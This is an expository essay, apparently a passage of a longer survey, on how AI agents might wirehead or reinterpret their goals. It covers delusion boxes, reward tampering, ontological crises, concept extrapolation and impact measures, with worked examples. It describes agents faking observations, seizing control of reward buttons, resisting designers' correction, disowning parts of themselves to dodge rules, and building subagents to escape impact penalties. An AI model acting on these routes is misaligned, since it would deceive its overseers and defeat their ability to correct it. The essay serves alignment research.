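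Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealized agents would use the box. Each agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every history of actions and observations, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The agents differ mainly in their utility functions.

| Agent | What earns utility | Uses the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in its observations | Yes | The box can always show the maximum reward |
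| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal reached, the sooner the better | Yes | The box can show them early |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes | The box can produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Not consistently | Fake observations reveal nothing about the world behind the box |

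The reinforcement-learning agent has to discover the box first. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, because the box pays a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would always pay the full reward. Using the box is therefore better once

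P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that earns 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent as sure as it needs to be, so higher honest earnings only delay its use of the box.

For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. If three fake observations would make the goal appear reached and the real work takes five steps, the box is better once P exceeds 2³⁻⁵, or one quarter.

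The argument for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that plans with full knowledge of its environment, though Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present all four results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems and proofs.

The three agents that use the box are wireheading, but this is not semantic wireheading, because none of them has changed what its goal means. The goal-seeking agent's utility function depends only on observations, so fake observations satisfy it as written, even though its designers wanted a clean floor and not just pictures of one. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake only its reward and leave its other observations unchanged.

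### Goals about the modeled world

One remedy is to score the agent on its world model, as mentioned earlier for the cleaning robot. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) has the agent first infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges their happiness by his belief that they are resting in the kitchen.

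He gives two small examples of such agents. In one, a switch keeps its value for four steps and then resets at random, and the agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch's current value. If the agent watches the switch, it can predict three steps out of four and must guess the other, so its average score is (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it feeds itself fake observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

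Hibbard does not prove that this works for every such agent, and he notes an exception. In a world without chance, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything, so it no longer gains anything by observing.

### Judging a new goal by the present one

An agent with a goal about the world might still replace that goal with an easier one. As in the standard reply to wireheading, the agent uses its current goal to judge the plan to replace it.

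Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1 forever. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future, and they distinguish three ways it might do this.

Suppose the cleaning robot can either keep its goal or replace it with one that every floor satisfies. If it keeps its goal, the floor will be clean on eight of the next ten days. If it replaces the goal, it will have no reason to sweep, and the floor will be clean on only one of those days. Each day on which the robot's goal is satisfied is worth 1.

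| How the robot evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Install the easy goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: by the goal it will have then | 8 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant: by its present goal, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic: by its present goal, predicting how the change will affect its actions | 8 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of the result in each row. They show that a realistic agent will keep acting optimally by its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself. This strengthens an earlier proof by Hibbard, which covered only agents that change themselves when they expect a strict improvement.

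The result holds only if the agent's original way of choosing actions is optimal by the realistic standard. The agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world must also not depend on whether it has modified itself, and it must know which of its actions would modify it. The result covers only changes the agent makes to itself, not changes made by others. The agent could still fake its observations, so a designer would still need something like Hibbard's remedy. Another drawback is that a realistic agent will also resist its designers if they try to correct a badly written goal.

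### Does the argument cover a change of meaning?

A realistic robot would refuse a new meaning of "dirt" if it considered adopting one as a plan. But the utility function in the theorem already assigns a number to every history, so the agent has no words to interpret. A robot whose goal is a sentence must use its concepts to turn that sentence into a number.

Hibbard's design shows how the argument can fail to cover those concepts. Designers cannot write a goal in terms of a model the agent has not learned yet, so they write specifications, such as descriptions or images, which the agent later matches to parts of its model. Hibbard accepts that the matches may change as the agent learns. He says his proof does not prevent the agent from improving its model, because the agent cannot use its present model to judge a more accurate one in advance and must learn the better model from past observations.

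The meaning of an agent's specification can therefore change without the agent evaluating the change. The agent protects the specification by predicting the effects of changing it, but it uses past observations to revise the model that gives the specification its meaning.

Hibbard's later work *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns of a related problem of accuracy: errors in a learned model carry over into the utility function, which can only approximate what the designers intended. But the dust robot's goal changed without any error in its model.

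There are at least five ways in which an agent could come to reinterpret its goal despite the argument.

#### The agent reads its goal with later concepts

A defender of the theorem could treat the matching procedure as part of the utility function. The theorem would then apply but would protect only the procedure. The robot's goal would be "no dirt on the floor, whatever 'dirt' means in my best model at the time", which would give it a reason to steer its own learning.

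Suppose the robot can study either hygiene, after which it will count dust as dirt, or geology, after which it will class dust as a mineral instead. It expects the floor to be free of crumbs and mud on nine days out of ten, but free of crumbs, mud and dust on only eight. Studying geology therefore scores higher, although it makes the floor no cleaner. The robot satisfies the formal definition of a realistic agent but behaves like a hedonistic one, because it judges each future by what it will mean by "dirt" then.

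The robot's designers could instead fix the goal as "no dirt, in the present sense of 'dirt'". This removes the robot's reason to study geology, but also stops it from improving a poor concept of dirt.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study a similar incentive in agents that learn their goals from rewards. In their example, a chess program assigns a two-thirds probability to its designers valuing a loss at −1 and a one-third probability to their valuing it at +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The program can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to 1. Only the second possibility allows a reward of 1 after a loss, so the program would then assign that possibility a probability of 1. It therefore values this plan at 1 and ranks it above the neutral position.

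The proposed solution allows only actions whose expected rewards match what the agent's current beliefs about its goal predict. Losing is then worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. The rule prevents the agent from manufacturing evidence about which goal is right, but it assumes that states such as a lost game keep their meaning. Designers would need a similar rule for concepts to cover the robot's choice of reading.

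#### The meaning shifts as a by-product of learning

A robot could also study geology for an unrelated reason and stop counting dust as dirt without wanting to. Such learning explains why a meaning might change, but not why the change should make the goal easier. Learning can just as well make a goal harder, as it does for the person who starts to count cows as pets.

An agent may drift toward easier meanings of its goal because it stops examining the goal once it thinks it has met it. Suppose a robot with a strict meaning of "dirt" keeps finding dirt and studying it, and has a 20% chance each day of switching to a loose meaning. With the loose meaning, it looks less often and has only a 5% chance each day of switching back. In the long run it will use the loose meaning 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80% of the time, although it never aimed for an easier goal. These rates are invented, and the idea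 needs to be tested in an experiment.

#### Training selects the new meaning

Many learning systems change through a training procedure that favors whatever leads to higher scores. Suppose the procedure compares two versions of the robot that clean equally well, but only the strict version counts dust as dirt. If each robot's score depends on its own concept of dirt, and the strict version reports a clean floor on seven days out of ten while the loose version reports one on nine, the procedure keeps the loose version. Neither robot has considered changing its goal, so neither could use its present utility function to reject the change.

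The outcome depends on whether the robots score themselves. If the separate box on the wall scores both robots, the one with the looser meaning of "clean" gains nothing from it, and training discourages that meaning once the robot leaves dust on the floor. Researchers can test this by comparing systems that grade themselves with systems that are graded independently.

#### Cheap estimates select thoughts

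Herd and colleagues' doubts about computing power suggest another route. An agent can learn which situations have tended to lead to rewards and rely on that, without predicting any particular outcome. This takes less computation than predicting the effects of every plan. People seem to use such estimates to narrow down the options they consider.

An agent has to choose what to think about as well as what to do, and predicting a whole future for every possible line of thought could be far too slow. Herd and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid in which the agent uses quick estimates to select thoughts but fully evaluates actions, such as rewriting its own motivation system.

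This hybrid might not prevent an agent from reinterpreting its goal, because reinterpretation can happen entirely in thought. Suppose the robot has often decided that something was not really dirt, finished early, and been rewarded for it. Its estimates will then favor the thought that dust is not really dirt either. When it later evaluates its actions in full, it will use this new meaning of "dirt". The designers could require a full evaluation of any thought that changes a term in the goal, but the agent would first have to recognize such thoughts.

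This is the most detailed explanation of why an otherwise careful planner might make its own goal easier, but it holds only if the learned estimates favor finishing over cleaning.

#### The present meaning is too vague

The theorem requires a utility function that assigns a definite number to every history, and a goal stated in ordinary words does not define one. Suppose a floor with fewer than 10 specks of dust per square metre is plainly clean, one with more than 50 is plainly dirty, and the robot's concept of "clean" leaves the cases in between undecided. If the robot considers counting floors with up to 50 specks as clean, its current concept gives it no reason not to.

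This is not yet semantic wireheading, because the robot has not counted any floor as clean that it once ruled out. But it may come to see 50 specks as plainly clean, which would move the doubtful range to between 50 and 90. It can then settle on 90 as its limit and count a floor as clean that was once plainly dirty.

Herd and colleagues point out that people may not know exactly what they mean by goals such as human happiness. Telling the agent to check with its owner before doing anything the owner might not like does not solve this problem, because the agent must interpret that instruction too.

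### The message and what it refers to

An agent's goal can be unclear for a deeper reason if the agent must infer it from signals. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealized agent that learns about its goal through its observations. They argue that the agent can never distinguish a message from what the message is about. If its designers send a large reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this conclusion, so the agent has a reason to take control of the reward.

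Suppose the robot's owner presses a button whenever the floor is clean. The robot considers two hypotheses, that its goal is a clean floor or that it is the button's signal. As long as the owner presses the button reliably, both hypotheses predict the same signals, so if the robot starts out thinking that a clean floor is nine times as likely to be its goal, it will still think so after a thousand signals. It could experiment by triggering the signal when the floor is dirty, but it would still not know whether a signal it had triggered itself counted as success.

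The argument applies to agents that learn their goals from observations and must work out what those observations refer to. It does not directly apply to an agent with a fixed utility function over states of the world, but Everitt and Hutter point out that such a function is hard to write, especially if the designers cannot understand how the agent represents those states. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen himself asks whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions.

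Everitt and Hutter anticipated part of the problem in 2016. They noted that a utility function that values the observed reward itself will always fit the evidence, whether or not the agent has tampered with the reward. But they suggested that the agent might initially give this function so little probability that it never has enough reason to tamper.

This reply works only if tampering makes the robot worse at cleaning. Let p be the probability that the signal is the goal. Suppose that if the robot leaves the button alone, the floor is clean and the signal is on 80% of the time, which is worth 0.8 under either hypothesis. If it fixes the signal permanently on and keeps cleaning, it loses the owner's feedback, and the floor is clean only 70% of the time. Tampering is then worth 0.7(1 − p) + p, which is more than 0.8 only if p is above one third. At p = 0.1 it is worth 0.73, so the robot leaves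 the button alone. But if the robot can clean just as well without feedback, tampering is worth 0.8(1 − p) + p, which is more than 0.8 for any p above zero, so a low starting probability doesn't protect the button.

Cohen and colleagues discuss five other approaches and have concerns about each of them:

- myopia, where the agent cares only about the near future
- imitation learning, where it copies people
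- quantilization, where it picks at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best
- risk aversion
- inverse reinforcement learning, where it infers a goal from how people act

Everitt and Hutter note that in the last of these, the agent still learns about people's actions through its senses, so it could tamper with that evidence to make an easier goal look correct.

Another objection, which comes up in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, is that trained systems may not aim at reward. Training uses reward to adjust a system's behavior, and the system may never form a hypothesis about what the reward refers to. If so, the argument could be correct about the idealized agent but not apply to such a system.

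The argument also does not show that an agent will change a meaning it has already settled on. If the robot is confident that its goal is a clean floor, ordinary signals give it no evidence that the goal is the signal itself. But if learning or training led it to believe that the signal was the goal, ordinary signals would give it no evidence against that belief either.

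## Goals whose terms change as the agent learns

Even an agent that is certain what its goal means may learn that the world contains nothing of the kind the goal describes. It must then either reinterpret the goal or stop pursuing it. Reinterpreting a goal is therefore not enough to count as semantic wireheading, and the hard part is deciding which reinterpretations preserve the original goal.

### The diamond maximizer

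The standard example is an imaginary agent that tries to make as much diamond as possible. *diamond maximizer*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), poses the problem of writing a program for such an agent, with unlimited computing power allowed. It defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The goal is deliberately simple. Chemists can define diamond more easily than people can define happiness or harm, so any difficulty that remains must come from something other than the complexity of human values.

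Suppose programmers had written this agent in 1900, before anyone knew that atoms have nuclei. Its world model would consist of indivisible atoms of several types, and its utility function would count atoms of the type "carbon" with four carbon neighbours. The agent then runs experiments whose results only nuclei can explain, and adopts a new model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, with no indivisible carbon atoms.

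If the utility function stays as written, it returns zero for every situation in the new model, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. If the agent still gave the old physics one chance in a million, it would put all its effort into that possibility. It would choose a plan that makes a single gram of diamond if atoms are indivisible over one that makes 1,000 tonnes only if atoms have nuclei, because only the first has a positive expected value.

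The sensible response is to reinterpret "carbon" as "nucleus with six protons". This makes an unachievable goal achievable by changing the meaning of a term without changing the world, so on a careless reading of the definition it counts as semantic wireheading. The ATI permits the change only if six-proton nuclei already correspond to the old carbon atoms, and the agent has to decide whether they do.

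### De Blanc's map between two models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the situation in which an agent's utility function refers to states of a model the agent no longer believes. De Blanc proposes translating the utility function from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. A designer could also avoid the crisis by defining utility over observations, which stay the same when the model changes, but de Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world.

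Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every step, the agent takes an action x, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities given by a matrix Tˣ. The agent then receives an observation, with probabilities for each state given by another matrix, A.

The translation φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. It runs from new to old because only the old states have known utilities. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which gives each new state the average utility of the old states it translates into. De Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse.

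He chooses the pair of maps that comes closest to satisfying four conditions:

T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ  and  T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹, for every action x

A₁ ≈ A₀φ  and  A₀ ≈ A₁φ⁻¹

The top line requires that each model can stand in for the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent can translate the new model's state into the old model, predict the effect there, and translate the result back. The bottom line requires corresponding states to look alike. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and infinite when the approximation rules out something that can happen.

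In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small steps. The best map from ten runs gave the translations below. The last column applies the same map to a goal he does not consider, standing on the third of the four old squares.

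| New square | Old square it translates into | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the result is that the agent should walk to the new right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions a less plausible answer, that the agent should stand one step short of that end because the corridor is longer than the agent thought. The observations rule this out because new square 4 looks like the middle of a corridor and old square 4 looked like the end, so a map that matched the two squares would have an infinite divergence.

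The translation is poor near the extra square. If the agent steps right from new square 4, translating into the old model and back correctly predicts that it will reach square 5. If it steps right from square 3, it will reach square 4, but the translated prediction gives square 4 only a 36% chance (0.503 × 0.715) and square 5 about 50%.

### Where the map leaves a choice

De Blanc's criterion for choosing a map does not refer to utility, so a map cannot score better by making the goal easier. This is the criterion's main protection against semantic wireheading. He also suggests that, before switching the agent on, designers could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. At that point the agent has had no chance to learn which translation would suit it.

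An agent that ran the procedure itself would still have some room to decide what counts as success. In the last column of the table, the middle square is worth about half. An agent that maximizes utility would walk on to square 4, but one that only checks whether it has met its goal needs a threshold, and the method doesn't supply one. Two of the five squares count as success at a threshold of 0.4, but only one does at 0.6.

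The search also found several local optima, maps that no small change would improve. De Blanc kept the one with the best score. An agent could instead repeat the search until it found a map it liked. If each run had a hypothetical 20% chance of producing one, ten runs would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one. The agent would then be choosing its map by utility, even though utility is not part of the criterion.

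Sometimes even a perfect search finds more than one best map between an agent's old model and its new one. Suppose the old model has two rooms, A and B, that look identical. The agent can stay where it is or switch rooms, and its goal is to be in room A. It then adopts a new model with two rooms, 1 and 2, that behave in the same way. Matching 1 with A and 2 with B gives a total divergence of zero, and so does the reverse. If the agent is in room 1, it has already achieved its goal under the first map but not under the second.

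A designer could use the agent's memory to break this tie. If the agent believed a moment ago that it was in room B and it has not moved, then its current room should translate to B. But de Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so it cannot use the agent's earlier belief about its location. He describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

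### The claim that fixed goals are unstable

In *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation*, McFadzean (2025) takes the more radical view that the agent never had a fixed goal to translate. McFadzean argues that fixed terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, are unstable under reflection, when the agent revises its models of the world and itself.

McFadzean starts by treating the goal as a finite expression G, such as a sentence or a formula, which has no value until something interprets it. He writes the interpretation as I(G, M_w, M_s), a number that depends on the expression, the world model and the self-model. He then claims that different world models can make equally accurate predictions.

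Suppose a floor has 12 crumbs, in three piles of four. One model of the floor lists every crumb. Another lists the piles, with the number and arrangement of the crumbs in each. Both predict the same camera images. If a robot's goal is "no more than five things on the floor", and "thing" means whatever its model lists, the robot fails under the first model, which lists 12 things, and succeeds under the second, which lists three.

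McFadzean next claims that an agent's predictions can converge while its interpretation does not. The robot might use the list of crumbs on odd days and the list of piles on even days, because each makes some calculations faster. Its predictions would never change, but its verdict on the same floor would alternate between failure and success for as long as the robot ran.

From this he concludes that no amount of intelligence, accuracy, reflection or learning is enough to guarantee a fixed terminal goal. The crumb example supports this conclusion, but he ends the proof with a much stronger claim, that fixed terminal goals "are not stable under reflection". A robot that also stores the rule "a thing is a crumb" can multiply three piles by four crumbs and get 12 under either model, so its goal stays the same whenever it switches between them. The argument shows only that an agent's goal may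 drift if nothing but accurate predictions constrains it.

McFadzean concedes most of this. He accepts that an agent can have stable goals if it has "additional semantic structure", such as a privileged ontology or an anchor in the outside world, and that a goal defined by an exact pattern of bits is stable, though trivial. His remedy, a set of limits on how interpretation may change, is also additional structure. It is therefore defensible to conclude that designers must supply something besides accurate prediction. De Blanc had already assumed this in 2011, when he looked for a map between an agent's old and new ontologies.

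The claim that prediction leaves structure open is also somewhat too broad. McFadzean supports it by noting that observation alone can't always identify what causes what. If a lamp and a fan are always on or off together, either could control the other. But an agent can test whether the lamp controls the fan by turning off the lamp and watching the fan. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A capable agent therefore has less freedom than Lemma 1 of the argument suggests. It still has some, because no experiment can determine whether a robot should count crumbs or piles.

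That remaining freedom conflicts with *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* (2025), a blog post dated three days before the paper. According to the post, goals have to drift as an agent learns, and only a loss of accuracy stops the agent from drifting towards an easier goal. The robot that counts piles and the one that tagged rooms dormant lose no accuracy, so on this account nothing would stop them.

### Pointing at things in the world

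If accurate prediction doesn't preserve a term's meaning from one model to another, something else must preserve it. *The Pointers Problem*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, discusses this problem for an AI that tries to satisfy a person's values. Those values mostly concern latent variables, such as trees or other people's happiness, which a model infers rather than observes directly. The AI has a different model, which may not contain those variables.

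Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world lower if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but misses a genocide that no picture shows. The AI concludes that people want genocides to stay out of the news. It has satisfied the person's estimate of how good the world is, but the person cared about the world itself. On this view, a faithful translation of the person's goal refers to the same things in the world as the person's own variables do, even if the person never learns their true values.

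Sometimes a term in a goal refers to nothing real. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, the result depends on the wording of the goal. "Every ghost is happy" is vacuously true, so the AI has succeeded completely. "As many happy ghosts as possible" scores zero under every plan, so no plan is better than another. Neither result is semantic wireheading, because the AI has learned a fact without changing what "ghost" means. But a good translation method would have to report that the term has no counterpart instead of returning the closest match.

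The post leaves open what it means for variables in two models to correspond. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer this for a limited class of variables. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Suppose dust spreads evenly, and let the two parts be the left and right halves of a room. Alice's variable "dusty" is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

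- Mediation: once Alice knows whether the room is dusty, the left half tells her nothing more about the right half.
- Redundancy: either half is enough to tell her whether the room is dusty.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable meets both conditions, Bob can work out its value from any variable of his own that also satisfies mediation. This follows because each half of the room reveals whether the room is dusty, so the halves share this information. Bob's variable accounts for everything the halves share, so it must include whether the room is dusty.

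Conversely, only natural latents guarantee a faithful translation, which here means that the old variable is a function of the new one. Bob might use the complete contents of either the left half or the right half as his variable, since either satisfies mediation. Alice can therefore be sure that he can recover her variable only if it is recoverable from each half alone, which is the redundancy condition.

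This separates some of the good concepts from the bad ones. The temperature of a gas is roughly a natural latent, because any sizeable portion of the gas reveals it. The tag "dormant", which the robot used to avoid sweeping, is not a natural latent, because neither half of the room reveals it.

The theorem can also apply to one agent before and after it learns something. The diamond agent's old physics failed in some experiments, but it may have correctly predicted how two chips from the same crystal would behave. If the new physics makes the same predictions about those chips, and "diamond" is a natural latent over them, the agent can still express its old concept in terms of nuclei.

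The theorem shows only that the robot can still express what "dirt" used to mean, not that it will keep using that meaning. If crumbs, dust and mud are all natural latents, a new model can express "crumbs, dust or mud", but it can express "crumbs or mud" just as well.

Most real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. On average, seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. If an agent had to decide which coins are "heads-heavy", a convenient reading of the term would be hardest to detect for these borderline coins.

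*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for having too few worked examples and connecting its mathematics to them too loosely. The criticism is fair here, because "dirt" and "authorized" are far messier than temperature, and nobody has shown that they meet the conditions even roughly.

### When several translations fit

Stuart Armstrong, whose definition of wireheading is based on narrow channels, has also studied cases where more than one translation is possible. He uses the term "model splintering" for a change of model that leaves old concepts no longer clearly applicable. He calls the remedy "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept from one model to the next.

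Suppose every speck of dirt a robot has seen was both brown and gritty. Counting the brown specks, counting the gritty specks, and averaging the two counts all give the same answer in every past case. The robot then enters a room with one smooth brown speck and four gritty white ones. Now the first rule gives 1, the second gives 4, and the average gives 2.5.

Armstrong's minimum requirement is that a new reward function agree with the old one wherever the old one applied:

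R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

Here e* is a situation in the new model, and q maps it to the old situation that remains when the agent ignores the new details, like the map F that repaired the ATI. This condition allows many absurd candidates, such as "count the brown specks, except the one by the door", so Armstrong also requires the new function to be simple. The goal has splintered if several simple functions meet the condition but disagree.

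On this account, some situations have no single faithful translation, and the agent should recognize when it is in one. It could then ask a person or choose an action that does well on every reading. For example, the robot could clean up all five specks, which brings every count to zero and removes the incentive to choose the rule that leaves one speck to clean instead of four. The account's weakness is that what counts as "simple" depends on the language in which the agent states its rules, which may itself have changed.

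Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested concept extrapolation on a video game in *CoinRun* (2023). In the original experiments, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When experimenters moved the coin, trained agents tended to run past it. Armstrong and colleagues report that their agent goes for the coin without any information about reward in the new levels. Since the training rewards fit both goals equally well, some assumption in the algorithm must have favoured the coin. The evidence comes from one simplified game, and several of the researchers worked for Aligned AI, the company that developed the method.

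Other formal work treats a translation as faithful if it gives the right answer in every case, including cases that have not come up. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents an ontology as a function that assigns numerical features to whatever the AI might do. A linear translation Ψ from the AI's ontology, λ̂, to the person's, λ, must satisfy Ψ∘λ̂ = λ. Suppose the robot's model records 2 grams of crumbs, 3 of dust and 5 of mud, while its owner thinks only in terms of total dirt. A translation that adds the three gives 10 grams, and it is faithful if the sum always equals the owner's total. A translation that leaves out dust gives 7 grams, so it fails. The paper also defines a stricter match, which must reproduce what the person would believe after seeing only part of what happened.

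That test works better for the robot than for the diamond agent. The owner's total is a real quantity that the new features can reproduce. But the number of indivisible carbon atoms was always zero, so a translation that reproduced it exactly would leave the diamond agent's goal unreachable.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) suggests a way to tell apart two meanings that normally coincide. Suppose an agent answers questions about the weather from a station's report. "Is it windy?" and "Does the report say it is windy?" have the same answer until the wind measurement fails and the report wrongly says there is no wind. If a different station checks the answers, an agent that performs optimally under every such change will stop relying on the faulty reading and infer the wind from the other measurements. A faithful reading of "wind" therefore still tracks the wind when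 the instruments change. The test depends on the second station, because if the faulty report were also used to mark the answers, the agent would do best by repeating it.

### Forced and optional changes

After learning about nuclei, the diamond agent had to find a new meaning for "carbon", because the old one referred to nothing. But nothing it learned gave it a reason to include silicon in the new meaning. The old physics already distinguished silicon from carbon, and the new physics does too, since a silicon nucleus has 14 protons and a carbon nucleus has six. An agent could argue for including silicon on the grounds that it forms crystals with the same structure as diamond, in which each atom bonds to four others, and that these bonds were what mattered all along. This would make the goal easier to satisfy, because the Earth's crust contains far more silicon than carbon.

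In other cases the discovery forces the agent to refine a term but doesn't settle how. About 1% of natural carbon atoms have seven neutrons instead of six. The old concept didn't distinguish them, so the agent must decide whether a crystal made of them is diamond. Counting them makes the goal slightly easier, since the agent can use all its carbon. It is also correct according to *diamond maximizer*, which allows any number of neutrons. Since the easier reading can be correct, the test for wireheading is whether the agent chose it because it was easier.

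One way to test whether an agent's interpretation of "diamond" depends on how easy the goal would be to satisfy is to give the same evidence to a second agent that wants as little diamond as possible. Counting the heavier atoms helps the first agent and hinders the second. If both agents start with the same understanding of "diamond" and reason alike, but only the first decides that the heavier atoms count, then ease has influenced at least one of them. De Blanc's criterion would give both agents the same map, as long as neither could rerun the search until it got an answer it liked.

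## Changing what counts as the agent and which outcomes are counted

An agent can make its goal easier to satisfy without changing what "dirt" or "diamond" means. Most goals and rules also depend on things their wording leaves out, such as what counts as part of the agent, which of its copies matter, and what it should compare an outcome with.

### A rule that covers less and less of the agent

The cleaning robot can also satisfy the rule "do not break anything" by narrowing what counts as itself, as it did with "dirt". Suppose it has three moving parts, an arm, a brush and a set of wheels, and on a given day each part either breaks something or doesn't, which gives eight possible situations. If all three parts count as the robot, only the situation in which no part breaks anything meets the rule. If the robot reclassifies the arm as equipment that it works beside, the situation in which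 only the arm breaks something also meets the rule. If it reclassifies all three parts, all eight situations meet the rule.

McFadzean calls this "self-model boundary dissolution" in *Adversarial Refinement Attacks*. He describes an agent that starts with a model of itself as a bounded evaluator, separate from the world, and has a rule against actions that violate some condition on the world. When it then adopts a diffuse self-model, the rule applies to fewer and fewer situations. He reports that the ATI blocks this, because it forbids enlarging the satisfaction region through a change of meaning alone.

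Whether the ATI rejects the change depends on how the agent describes its situations. If the robot records "the arm broke a vase", the ATI compares the same event before and after the change and rejects the new boundary. But if the robot records only "I broke something" or "I broke nothing", it records "I broke nothing" when its disowned arm breaks a vase. That description also met the rule before the change, so the ATI finds no violation. McFadzean allows for this problem in his commentary on the ATI, where the result for changes of self-model holds only if an admissible map exists between the old and new situations. For the test to work, a designer would have to describe situations by what physical parts do, without using "I".

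A designer could also set the agent's boundary with a fixed list of parts. This fails as soon as a repair shop fits a new arm, because the arm isn't on the list and the robot can use it to break things without violating the rule. If parts can be added to the list but never removed, a robot that sells its old arm to a neighbour stays responsible for anything that arm breaks.

McFadzean's account of refinement also lets an agent distribute itself, fragment itself or redraw its boundaries, as long as the evaluator stays distinct from what it evaluates. *Boundary Conditions for Self-Modification* (2025), a page on the same site, allows an agent to move to new hardware or a new body but prohibits "forking without continuity". The robot can meet both conditions and still stop counting its arm as part of itself, because it hasn't forked and its evaluator is even more distinct from the arm than before.

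### A helper outside the formula

AI safety researchers have studied a concrete version of this problem in impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed one called attainable utility preservation, or AUP, in *Conservative Agency*. The designer gives the agent its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary ones, R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent can expect to earn under Rᵢ if it takes action a in state s and then does its best to maximize Rᵢ. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

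Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ sets the strictness and Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty in proportion.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases, probably including the goal the designers should have written. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, using five random reward functions as the auxiliary goals was enough to prevent the side effects they tested for. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. AUP therefore also discourages an agent from becoming powerful.

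Each Qᵢ measures only what this agent could achieve. Stuart Armstrong exploited this in a 2020 post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A subagent is a separate machine that the agent builds to act for it. In his example, the agent is a robot that gets its reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which stands for becoming very powerful. The single auxiliary function rewards the agent for standing on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting.

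Suppose each turn of delay multiplies a reward of 1 by 0.9, and the robot is two moves from a teleporter. It needs two moves and a jump to reach the red button, so its attainable reward is 0.9³ = 0.729. Moving one step closer would raise this to 0.81, and moving one step away would lower it to 0.656. With a large enough λ, the penalty works as intended, and the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

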